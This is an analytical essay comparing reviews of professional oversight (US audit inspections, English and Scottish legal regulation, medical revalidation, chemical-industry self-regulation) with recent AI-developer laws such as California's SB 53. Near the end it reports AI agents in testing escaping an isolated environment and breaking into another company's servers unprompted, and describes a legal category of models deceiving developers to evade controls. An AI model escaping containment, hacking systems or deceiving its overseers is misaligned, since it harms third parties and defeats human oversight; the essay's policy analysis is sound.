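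In June the new board proposed dropping some of its 2024 quality control standards, including a rule that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to judge their systems (Corso 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Logothetis also outlined a new approach to inspections (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). By August the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). A senior SEC official wants the board to give up its separate rules on auditors' independence (Business Report, *The SEC may make audits less complicated*).

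The SEC may also take over much of the board's enforcement. It began hiring for its own auditing enforcement group in March, though it has not said that the group will replace the board's investigators. The National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) infers from the timing and the budget cuts that it will. There is a reasonable case for the move, since the law makes the board keep its investigations confidential until they end, and the SEC's chief accountant complained that firms drag them out to delay publicity.

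The act protects the board's existence, but the SEC controls its budget and membership. Like British Columbia's superintendent, the board can therefore lose much of its force while its statute stays in place, although a smaller board may still inspect well.

### Clementi and the Legal Services Board

The English reform of legal services began in 2003, when Lord Falconer, the Lord Chancellor, asked Sir David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to review legal regulation in England and Wales. No collapse or crime had prompted the review. The Law Society both represented and disciplined solicitors, and the Bar Council did the same for barristers. The Law Society had also handled clients' complaints badly for years.

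Clementi reported in December 2004. He considered giving all regulation to a single new authority, but recommended that the professional bodies keep day-to-day regulation if they separated it from their work for members. He proposed a Legal Services Board to oversee them, with power to intervene, and a separate office to take over complaints from the profession.

Falconer published a white paper in 2005 and a draft bill in 2006, and he remained Lord Chancellor for most of the bill's passage through Parliament. The Legal Services Act passed in October 2007. The Board took on its main powers in January 2010, and the change passed the ten-year test in 2020. Most of the Board's members must be lay people. Regulators need its approval to change their rules, and it can direct and fine them.

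Regulation and representation are not fully separate. In legal services, the Law Society and the Bar Council are still the approved regulators, although they have handed the work to the Solicitors Regulation Authority and the Bar Standards Board. Clementi's compromise may have lasted partly because it let the professional bodies keep their formal status as regulators.

### Roberton and the Scottish act

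Scotland's review also began without a scandal. A Scottish Parliament committee traced it to a series of reports since December 2015, with calls for change from the legal sector, professional bodies and consumer groups. Ministers asked Esther Roberton, a former chair of several public bodies, to lead the independent review, and she reported in October 2018.

Her main recommendation, which went further than Clementi's, was that a single regulator, independent of government and the profession, should take over regulation from the Law Society of Scotland, the Faculty of Advocates and a small association of commercial attorneys. According to Legal Futures' *Review urges single regulator for all Scottish lawyers*, she acknowledged that no other jurisdiction had gone as far but argued that good regulation "should be independent of those being regulated".

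The Law Society of Scotland objected at once. It argued in Scottish Legal News' *Law Society strongly opposed to Roberton review’s single regulatory body for solicitors* that a new body could weaken public protection and raise clients' costs, and that Roberton had not consulted lawyers about the idea. The point about cost has some weight because about 995 of Scotland's 1,160 solicitors' firms were sole traders or had no more than three partners, so a new regulator's fixed costs would fall largely on small practices or their clients. The Society supported some of her other proposals, according to its *Legal services review*.

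In October 2021 the Scottish government consulted on three options: a single regulator, an English-style supervisor and a more modest reform of the existing system. A majority of respondents opposed the single regulator, though the researchers who analysed the replies advised caution about that result. Lawyers had much more reason to reply than the general public. Only 7% of respondents supported the English model, according to Legal Futures' *Scotland "polarised" on single legal services regulator*.

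That figure helps to explain why Scotland did not reach the same compromise as England. Most lawyers preferred to keep the existing system, while their critics wanted a wholly independent regulator, so few on either side campaigned for the compromise. A caption in Legal Futures' *Scotland edges closer to full-blooded ABSs* suggests that Roberton herself did not want a "halfway house". In December 2022 ministers rejected both a single regulator and a supervisor, choosing what Legal Futures' *Scotland shies away from single legal regulator but backs ABSs* called the least radical option. They did adopt plans to let non-lawyers own law firms and to restrict the title "lawyer".

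The resulting law, the Scottish Parliament's *Regulation of Legal Services (Scotland) Act 2025*, did not adopt Roberton's independent regulator. It divides existing regulators into two categories and requires those in the first, which include the Law Society, to use an independent regulatory committee "where necessary". The Scottish Parliament, the public body Consumer Scotland and an advisory panel can ask for a review of a regulator's performance, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Regulation of Legal Services (Scotland) Act*. The existing complaints commission can also set minimum standards for how regulators handle complaints. The Society presents the act as the result of its decade-long campaign for new legislation.

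These are real checks, but the professional body remains the regulator, so Roberton's main recommendation failed at the first of the five stages, the government's response. Some of the other changes may take time to arrive, since the government was still consulting on how to bring the act into force when Consumer Scotland's *Implementation of the Regulation of Legal Services (Scotland) Act 2025* (2025) appeared in November 2025. The *Regulation of Legal Services (Scotland) Act 2025* (2025) also requires ministers to review the main changes later.

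### Does independence from the state protect clients?

Lawyers have an argument against outside control that auditors and engineers cannot easily use. Lawyers defend people whom the state prosecutes, detains or tries to deport, and they sue ministers. If ministers could direct the solicitors' regulator or dismiss its board, a minister who lost a series of deportation cases could punish the solicitor who won them. Even if no minister ever used the power, other lawyers might become reluctant to take clients facing deportation.

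In Scotland, ministers introduced a bill in 2023 that would have let them review regulators' performance and, in some circumstances, regulate legal businesses themselves. Senior judges, led by the Lord President, Lord Carloway, objected that this threatened the independence of the legal profession, and the government responded by removing most of these powers from ministers. The Lord President already had a general supervisory role over legal regulation, according to the notes to the *Regulation of Legal Services (Scotland) Act 2025* (2025), so the bill could give the powers to him instead.

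Consumer bodies reply that a regulator can be independent of ministers without being controlled by lawyers. Supporters of a single regulator told the Scottish government that self-regulation let the profession judge itself. Most people use a solicitor to buy a house, make a will or get divorced. If the solicitor loses their deposit, they gain nothing from a regulator that is independent of ministers but sympathetic to solicitors.

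The consumer side has the stronger argument on the principle. The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Role of Lawyers* (1990), which the profession often cites, allow an independent statutory authority to hear disciplinary cases. Lawyers are right that the details matter, because a body that ministers appoint and fund may not stay independent. But judges or a parliamentary committee could make the appointments, and English law already requires the Lord Chancellor to consult the Lord Chief Justice about appointments to the Legal Services Board.

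The independence argument only partly explains the Scottish outcome. Ministers rejected the single regulator in December 2022, before the judges objected to the bill. The Law Society's immediate complaints in 2018 were about cost, protection and consultation. Lawyers may well have raised independence during the consultation too, but the argument most clearly affected ministers' powers rather than the choice of regulator.

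### What decided each result

| Reform | Legislation | Political sponsor | Main cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American audit, 2002 | Bill under way before WorldCom | Two committee chairs, from different parties | Audit firms and listed companies | Statutory board, now with a smaller budget |
| British audit, from 2018 | No bill published | Nine business secretaries by January 2026 | Large companies, their directors and auditors | Some change, no new regulator |
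| English legal services, from 2004 | Draft bill within two years | One Lord Chancellor from review to late in the bill's passage | Lawyers, through their fees | Oversight board since 2010 |
| Scottish legal services, from 2018 | Bill after more than four years | Ministers who rejected the main proposal | Law firms, most of them very small | Law Society remains regulator |

In England and Wales, reform seems to have depended most on whether the minister who backed it stayed in office. Falconer commissioned Clementi's review and stayed long enough to turn its main proposals into a bill, although no disaster forced him to. Clark lost his job four months after accepting Kingman's report, while Brexit dominated Parliament. Each of his successors could support the reform in principle and leave the bill to a later minister.

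Cost to business became decisive only later. The government knew in 2019 that new duties would cost companies money, and it accepted them. By 2026 it had made reducing such costs a priority, and nobody in government was committed enough to audit reform to defend an exception. The delay therefore let ministers with different aims reconsider the decision.

These four cases do not show whether a determined sponsor or a drafted bill mattered more, because a determined minister usually gets a bill written. The American case suggests that a bill can matter on its own, because senators who had shown little interest in audit regulation in the spring voted for Sarbanes's text in July. British ministers had no drafted bill after Carillion collapsed. If another large company fails, Kingman's report and the white paper will still be available, but Parliament will have to wait for officials to write a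 bill.

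## Does firmer oversight improve how professionals work?

A lasting reform may still achieve little. Researchers have studied in detail how the American audit board's inspections affect auditors' work. They know less about how revalidation affected doctors' patients, and very little about how compulsory training affects building safety. The chemical industry is a useful comparison because its companies adopted a code of conduct that nobody enforced.

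### Do inspections improve audits?

The American board, the PCAOB, inspects the largest audit firms every year and the rest at least once every three years, which leaves no uninspected American auditors of listed companies for comparison. Some of the clearest evidence therefore comes from abroad. Foreign audit firms whose clients' shares trade in the United States must also accept inspection, but some governments do not let the American inspectors in.

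Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors whom the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, could inspect with auditors in countries that blocked its inspections. The two groups had looked similar before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also did less "earnings management", the use of accounting choices to make profits look better or steadier. The benefit appeared in countries both with and without their own audit regulator.

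One of these measures, how often auditors warn that a client might fail, may be misleading. Aobdia's *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* tested common measures against the board's findings on individual audits. Several predicted which audits the inspectors would criticise. But inspectors found fault more often with audits that included such a warning, perhaps because some auditors treated it as a substitute for further work. More warnings are therefore weak evidence of better auditing, though Lamoreaux's other two measures also suggest that auditing improved.

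The benefit also reached companies outside the board's authority. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies from 55 countries whose shares did not trade in the United States but whose auditors also had clients listed there. These companies' audits improved after the auditor's first inspection, so the auditors seem to have changed how they worked for all their clients.

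DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied how American audit firms' opinions changed with the criticism they received from inspectors. In 2010 the PCAOB, which oversees these firms, told its inspectors to concentrate on how auditors test internal controls, the procedures inside a company that should stop errors and fraud from reaching its accounts. An auditor who finds a material weakness in these controls has to issue an adverse opinion, and risks losing the client. Of the 13,933 opinions DeFond and Lennox analysed from 2010 to 2013, 409 were adverse. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% when inspectors had faulted a firm's work on controls in 2.7% of the audits they examined, and 5.2% when they had faulted it in 38.5%.

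Two other results suggest that auditors did not issue more adverse opinions just to placate the inspectors. Criticism of other parts of a firm's audits made no difference to its opinions on controls. Criticised firms also issued more adverse opinions to companies that later had to correct their accounts, the companies most likely to deserve them. But inspectors pick riskier audits to examine, so their findings may not represent a firm's work as a whole. DeFond and Lennox also did not test whether investors lost less money.

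Inspections can also make good auditors work less. In *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, Aobdia found that when PCAOB inspectors identified a deficiency in an audit, the firm put more effort into that audit and into uninspected audits run by the same office or partner. If inspectors found nothing, quality fell the next year and the hours worked fell two years later, according to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly*. Aobdia suggested that auditors relax because the board is less likely to pick the same audit again, and that some may wonder whether they have been doing more than necessary. Firms' internal inspections have a similar weakness. According to *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, teams can often predict which audits the firm will check, work harder on those, and return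 to their previous level of effort after a good rating.

Clients only partly discipline audit firms. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman studied 483 inspection reports and found that bad reports did not reduce a firm's market share, according to the magazine CFO. Aobdia found that a client was more likely to change auditors when the inspectors criticised its own audit. Both findings can be true because the public reports do not name the companies whose audits they criticise, so other clients learn little from them.

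It is less clear that other countries have gained as much. *Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards* (Carson, Lamoreaux, Simnett and colleagues, 2026) compared countries over 20 years, before and after they set up a public board to oversee auditors. It found some evidence of better audits, but the result depended on how the study measured quality and designed the comparison. *Auditing the auditors*, a summary from two of the researchers' own university, Amsterdam Business School, states that the boards improved audits but omits this caveat. It adds that publishing inspection findings and having enforcement powers seemed to matter. Most of the 170 inspectors surveyed for *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* (Hanlon and Shroff, 2022) thought that auditors often changed their procedures in response to feedback, but they were judging the value of their own work.

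### Better audits or softer inspectors?

The share of audits in which inspectors find a deficiency looks like the obvious measure of quality, but it depends on the inspectors as well as the auditors. Liu and Matsuno (2026), in *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*, express this as a simple product:

reported deficiency rate = chance that the work is deficient × chance that inspectors detect and report it

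If 30% of audits are deficient and inspectors detect 80% of those, they will report a deficiency rate of 24%. If they become less thorough and detect only 60%, the reported rate falls to 18%, although the audits are no better.

At the four largest firms, the average share of inspected audits with deficiencies in the work on controls rose from 3.8% in 2010 to 32.7% in 2013. Inspectors were looking harder, and according to DeFond and Lennox's evidence the auditors were improving, so the rise does not show that auditing got worse.

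Reported deficiency rates have fallen more recently. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the audit industry's own Center for Audit Quality, treats a 13% fall in deficiencies at the six largest networks in one year as a sign of the profession's commitment to improvement. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) raises the possibility that the inspectors have changed instead. The PCAOB's smaller budget and new leadership make that a reasonable suspicion, but the rate alone cannot confirm or refute it.

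### Revalidation and the doctors who left

British doctors have had to revalidate since December 2012. The best study of the effects, *Does regulation increase the rate at which doctors leave practice?* (Gutacker, Bloor and colleagues, 2019), followed 19,334 consultants, or senior doctors, in English NHS hospitals from April 2009 to the end of 2015. About 18% of them stopped treating patients there during that time.

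After the policy began, consultants waiting for their first revalidation left at 2.33 times the earlier rate, after adjusting for age, specialty and other differences. Those who had passed still left at 1.85 times the earlier rate, so revalidation was probably not the only pressure. A reorganisation of the NHS and a lower limit on pension savings, both dating from 2012, may also have encouraged consultants to leave. Gutacker and colleagues suggest attributing the increase among those who had passed to these other pressures, and only the difference between the two groups to revalidation. This would mean that revalidation raised the departure rate by about a quarter.

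That estimate could be too high or too low. Consultants who already planned to retire had little reason to complete the process and would count as waiting, which would exaggerate the effect. But consultants who had passed still faced yearly appraisals, and if these drove some of them out, the estimate would leave out those departures and understate the effect.

The researchers also checked whether the worse doctors were leaving, using deaths within 30 days of admission among patients aged 60 to 89. After adjusting for the patients' condition and the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference between consultants who left and those who stayed. Death rates are a crude measure of a doctor's skill, but these results give no sign that revalidation removed the weakest consultants. The study was not designed to show whether those who stayed became better doctors, which was one of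 the policy's aims.

Some of the change was paperwork. In the three years before revalidation, 7,994 doctors gave up their licences, and 33,148 did so in the three and a half years after it began. Many had probably already stopped seeing patients and kept the licence out of habit, so the register became more accurate. Revalidation also seems to have made appraisal more regular. NHS contracts had required appraisal since 2003, but only 64% of English hospital consultants had an annual appraisal in 2010, compared with 88% in 2015–16.

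Doctors who answered a national survey had spent an average of 26.4 hours preparing for and attending their latest appraisal. If each of the roughly 140,000 NHS doctors spent that long every year, the total would be about 3.7 million hours, equal to the working year of more than 2,000 doctors. Some of this time would have gone on appraisal anyway, and some may be useful, but patients get fewer appointments as a result.

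*Reforming regulatory relationships* (Tazzyman, Bryce and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with clinical and other staff in a range of health organisations. It concludes that employers had become intermediaries between doctors and the General Medical Council. That makes it more likely that somebody notices a struggling doctor, but interviews cannot show how often this happens or whether patients are safer.

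### Does compulsory training change practice?

There is good evidence on training courses, mostly from health care. Cochrane, which pools the results of medical trials, has found that educational meetings raise the share of clinicians who follow the recommended practice by a median of six or seven percentage points. This modest gain comes from trials of particular courses with a defined aim. Mandatory continuing professional development (CPD) rules usually let professionals choose the activity, so their effect could easily be smaller.

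Researchers do not seem to have isolated the effect of making continuing professional development compulsory. In British medicine, it is one of several kinds of evidence that doctors submit for revalidation, along with patient feedback and records of complaints, so nobody can separate its contribution. Ontario's rule for engineers is too recent to have measurable results. Canadian provinces adopted their rules for engineers at different times, which would allow a comparison, but the obvious measure is complaints, and clients may complain more because a regulator has become better known.

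Bélanger's call for mandatory training after Elliot Lake therefore rested more on common sense than on proof. The task force's plan to match training to the risk of an engineer's work is also sensible but untested.

### An industry code without penalties

In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, launched a programme called Responsible Care. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, with no outside check required. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". *Industry Self-Regulation Without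 Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the association had not expelled anyone for failing to comply.

King and Lenox tested two predictions. Members might improve without penalties, because laggards would be embarrassed in front of their peers and companies would share good methods. Or poor performers might join for the reputation and change nothing. The study compared members with other chemical companies in a sample of about 1,500 companies, allowing for plant size and products, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

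The result is weakened because companies chose whether to join. If those with the hardest problems were the most likely to sign up, members would look bad even if the programme helped them. A second analysis dealt with this by relying on plants that changed status, but there were few of these and it found no statistically significant effect.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger repeated the test on 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 companies from 1988 to 2001. They weighted pollution by toxicity and divided it by the number of employees, a rough substitute for output. Members at first appeared to do better, as their air pollution on this measure fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s, compared with 2.6% for non-members.

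To separate the effect of Responsible Care from differences between companies that joined and those that did not, the study predicted membership partly from conditions at a company's other plants. Suppose that local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has more reason to join the programme, but the pressure in New Jersey should not directly change what its Louisiana plant emits. If the Louisiana plant gets cleaner after Dow joins, the programme is a likely cause. The study found that members' plants reduced their pollution no more than similar plants outside the programme, and in some versions of the analysis their toxic air pollution was 7% to 9% higher. The method assumes that cleaner technology does not spread between a company's plants. The study's statistical checks support this but do not prove it.

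The code may have done better on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that membership cut accidents by well over half. Members had more reason to follow the safety advice than the pollution advice, because an explosion can destroy a company's own plant, while most pollution harms other people. King and Lenox had expected shared knowledge to work best where companies themselves benefited from using it.

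The nuclear industry has a stronger arrangement. Its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants and has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Responsible Care later required third-party audits, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, so the studies of its early years do not show how the present version works. It is also not an exact parallel for a profession, because a chemical company could leave the association and stay in business, while an Ontario engineer who loses a licence cannot practise independently.

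### What oversight costs

The direct cost of the American audit board has grown quickly. *Reforming PCAOB*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, reports that the board's budget rose 40% between 2022 and 2025, before the cut for 2026. Companies pay most of the budget through a compulsory fee. The 2026 budget works out to about $43,000 per company across the more than 8,400 that Cato counts, though large companies pay far more than small ones.

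Audit fees probably matter more. DeFond and Lennox found that fees rose after inspectors criticised a firm's work on controls, although the rise was statistically significant only for firms inspected annually. Higher fees cost clients money but are also a sign that auditors did more work. Studies like this cannot show whether that work was worth the price.

The board has already tried to make auditing cheaper. In 2006 its inspectors concluded that its first standard on internal controls made audits inefficient and too costly, and the board replaced it the next year. The share of the four largest firms' opinions that were adverse then fell from 6.3% in 2007 to 1.9% in 2010. Companies may have improved their controls, but auditors were also missing more problems. Among these firms' clients that later had to correct their accounts, the share with an adverse opinion fell from 19.9% in 2005 to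 3.8% in 2010. That decline began before the new standard, so the standard caused at most part of it.

When oversight leads professionals to leave, the effect can be good or bad, depending on who leaves. Liu and Matsuno cite DeFond and Lennox's finding that inspections drove lower-quality auditors out of the market. The consultants who left, by contrast, seemed to be as good as those who stayed. A likely reason is that inspectors examined the auditors' work, while doctors all had to assemble much the same file for revalidation. A weak doctor with good paperwork could pass, and a competent one near retirement might decide not to bother.

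Delay is the most visible drawback of firmer oversight in construction. England's Building Safety Regulator has 12 weeks to decide whether work on a new higher-risk building can start, but during 2025 it often took far longer. These delays hold up homes for people who need them, and slow decisions on repairs can leave residents living in buildings with dangerous cladding.

### How to measure harm that did not happen

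Fatal failures are rare, so counting them is a poor way to judge a reform. Suppose a province averages one fatal building collapse every ten years, and a new rule halves the risk. The chance of a decade without a collapse rises from about 37% to about 61%, so one such decade is weak evidence that the rule worked. If 20 provinces adopted the rule and 20 did not, the expected totals over ten years would be ten collapses with the rule and 20 without it. Even if the rule had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

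Researchers therefore count more common events, such as corrected accounts, complaints or deficiencies. These measures have their own risks, as Aobdia's work on auditors' warnings showed, and professionals may learn to improve the measure without improving their work.

The way a government introduces a rule can make the rule much easier to evaluate. The General Medical Council spread the first revalidations over several years, and about 1.9% of the consultants in Gutacker's study passed each month. If the Council had assigned the dates at random, researchers could have compared doctors who went early with similar doctors who were still waiting. Gutacker and colleagues made some use of the different dates, but the dates were not necessarily random, and the researchers did not have the scheduled dates for doctors who left before being revalidated.

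An inspectorate could also check whether its grading stays consistent over time. The audit board already selects some audits for inspection at random and others because they look risky. It could publish the results of the random group separately, and each year have inspectors regrade some old files without knowing the original results. If they were more lenient than their predecessors, a fall in deficiencies would not be good evidence that audits had improved.

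Liu and Matsuno are trying to separate the two parts of the deficiency rate statistically. Their model distinguishes auditors who work harder because they fear this year's inspection from those who want a clean record to get lighter inspections later. They submitted the design in February 2026, before producing results, which makes it harder to adjust the method until it gives an interesting answer. But the model treats audit fees and clients' behaviour as fixed, so it cannot be used to weigh the benefits of inspection against its full cost.

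Engineering regulators could use a simpler method, drawing a random sample of completed designs from before and after a new rule, removing the names and dates, and paying independent engineers to look for errors. Serious calculation errors are much more common than collapses, so a few hundred designs might be enough to show a change. Ontario could still do this for the years on either side of 2023 if engineers have kept their drawings.

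## What has followed official reviews of how AI developers are overseen?

In September 2025 California passed the first American state law aimed at frontier AI developers, three months after a review its governor commissioned. The law makes large developers publish their safety practices and follow them, but it omits the independent checks the reviewers wanted. The European Union and Australia postponed or dropped planned rules on AI. Australia then changed course after an American company's AI system broke into a government website.

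None of these reforms is old enough for the ten-year test. The table shows how far each review's main proposal had progressed by December 2026.

| Official review | What it wanted | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European expert group, 2019 | Rules matched to the risk of each use of AI | Act passed in 2024, duties on high-risk uses postponed |
| Australian Senate committee, 2024 | A law on high-risk uses of AI | Dropped by the government in December 2025 |
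| California working group, 2025 | Disclosure by frontier developers, with outside checks | Law in force since January 2026, without the outside checks |
| Australian rapid review, 2026 | A regulator and compulsory incident reports | All 18 recommendations accepted, no law yet |
| Australian joint committee, 2026 | Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | Some advice adopted as policy, no law yet |

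### From a veto to a law in California

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, after objections from the technology industry. He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, to advise the state on governing AI. Their group could not compel evidence and worked mostly from published research. It released a draft report in March 2025, took comments and finished it on 17 June.

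Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". They recommend that the state rely on developers' expertise, since developers know the most about their models, but have independent people check their claims. They drew on past cases, including tobacco companies' suppression of research on the harm their products did. They declined to support or oppose any particular bill.

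Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, already had a smaller bill before the legislature. On 9 July he expanded it to draw on the group's recommendations (Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed the expanded bill, SB 53, on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. None of the reviews of professions led to a law that took effect within six and a half months.

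This was easier because Wiener had a bill ready, and because Newsom, who had commissioned the review, could sign a law based on it without seeming to abandon his veto. The main developers had also already published their own safety policies, so the law required little new of them. These circumstances make it hard to say how much the review achieved. Wiener had wanted developers to disclose their safety practices since SB 1047, and the report may mainly have identified the parts of his programme that Newsom would accept.

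### The principles and the clauses

The full text of the act, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), opens with findings that repeat several of the group's principles almost word for word, but the operative clauses follow those principles less closely.

| Subject | Working group, June 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Developers should disclose risks and what they do about them | Large developers publish and obey a safety framework, and summarise risk assessments for each new model |
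| Outside evaluation | A key instrument, with legal protection for independent researchers | Large developers describe their approach to using third parties; no duty to use any, and no protection for researchers |
| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors, and breaches of company policy | Covers employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents |
| Incidents | Report harms and other unintended outcomes | Report a short list of severe incidents, normally within 15 days |
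| Training data and effects in use | More disclosure of both | No new duty on data, little on effects |
| Who is covered | Thresholds that can change with the technology | Fixed thresholds, which a state department reviews each year |

The group's sixth principle named three instruments of transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information. The matching finding in the act omits third-party evaluations. Another finding copies the group's sentence on the benefits of transparency but stops before the words "trust-but-verify approach". SB 1047 and earlier proposals had included compulsory audits, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. Leaving out third-party evaluations weakened the group's proposal, because the state then has to trust developers' accounts of their own work.

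San Francisco Public Press reports that legislators made whistleblower protection under SB 53 harder to obtain while bargaining with industry in the final weeks. It also claims that the group had recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties, but the group said only that wider cover would bring more accountability at a greater cost. The act does meet one of the group's concerns. Bommasani and colleagues worried that an employee who reported a breach of company safety policy would have no protection if the company had broken no law. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, such a breach is now illegal and a covered employee can report it.

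Legislators also changed who would run the system. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have sent incident reports to the attorney general, who could also redefine which developers the law covered. In the version described in a later Assembly analysis, the reports would go to the state's emergency office, and the Department of Technology could only advise the legislature on the definition. One change strengthened the bill instead. The bill originally defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the act lowered the death threshold to 50 deaths or serious injuries.

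The act applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only if the developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have crossed the first threshold in January 2026, and only OpenAI was known to have crossed both. Others may have done so since.

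Only the larger developers can be fined, up to $1 million for each violation. Each writes the framework it has to follow, and can relax it as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

### Narrow by design

Supporters and critics of California's AI law, SB 53, agree that it is narrow but disagree about whether that is a fault. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves room to experiment, while technical rules or approval before release would target hypothetical harms. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

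ARI's description matches the text of the act. The emergency office receives summaries of developers' assessments and reviews incident reports, but it has no power under the act to inspect a developer or test a model. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, describes the approach more favorably, as one that empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. It also concludes, however, that California must strengthen its means of evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

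The Carnegie report is a partly internal assessment, because some of the people who worked on it also wrote the California report. According to its contributor notes, Cuéllar, who co-led the original review, has since moved to the AI developer Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. Another contributor has joined the state's emergency office. Few people understand frontier AI well, so some movement between reviewers, regulators and companies is probably unavoidable, as it was in audit, but it still gives outsiders a reason to want somebody else to check the companies' claims.

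Reason's argument is strongest on technical standards, because in 2025 nobody could be sure which tests would predict harm. It is weaker on incident reports, which were meant to supply the missing evidence. Apart from theft or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, the act covers three kinds of incident:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
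- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Suppose an AI system enters a hospital's network without permission and wipes a month of appointments, costing the hospital $20 million but injuring nobody. The developer does not have to tell California unless the system also deceived the developer in the way the act describes. The group had suggested defining incidents by their harmful results, including damage to property and financial interests, so that officials would learn of dangers they had not foreseen.

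### What California has enforced

The law took effect before its official reporting system was ready. When Mondaq's guide for lawyers, *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, appeared, the emergency office had published contact details for reports but not the system itself. The public cannot tell whether developers have reported anything since, because reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the office's yearly summaries do not begin until 2027. Those summaries will be anonymous, and with so few companies covered, officials may have to leave out a good deal to avoid identifying them.

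No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by December 2026, although an incident that July had given the state an obvious reason to consider one. Some of the AI agents OpenAI was testing, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, without being told to do either. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and then served a subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into incidents involving OpenAI's models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

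On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he claims that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its testing, created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found, and that it has been open about what happened. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

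The press accounts do not mention SB 53. The act may still matter in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law can also cover breaches of other statutes, but the break-in fits SB 53's definitions poorly. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was probably far below $1 billion. The clause on deception might apply, although lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI and what the test was designed to provoke. The act's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk could be more useful, because Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive.

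The older laws also offered remedies beyond the fines that developers face under SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that the orders would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments. These orders would matter far more than the fines sought in the suit, which are only $2,500 per violation. Bonta spoke of 80 known incidents, and if a court counted each of them once, OpenAI would owe $200,000.

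California has a lot to lose from a long fight with the AI industry. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. An attorney general who has to win his own election could sue anyway, but a regulator whose budget the governor controls might find it harder.

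### Auditors and outside verification

States began to restore the missing checks in 2026. California enacted SB 813, on outside verification of AI, and AB 1405, on AI auditors. Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois, California and New York as the states that have legislated on frontier developers' safety frameworks and incident reports.

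The California bills did not originally require anyone to be audited. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had a defence if sued over harm caused by their models. AB 1405 would have created something close to a register for a new profession, requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct, and giving the public a way to report their misconduct.

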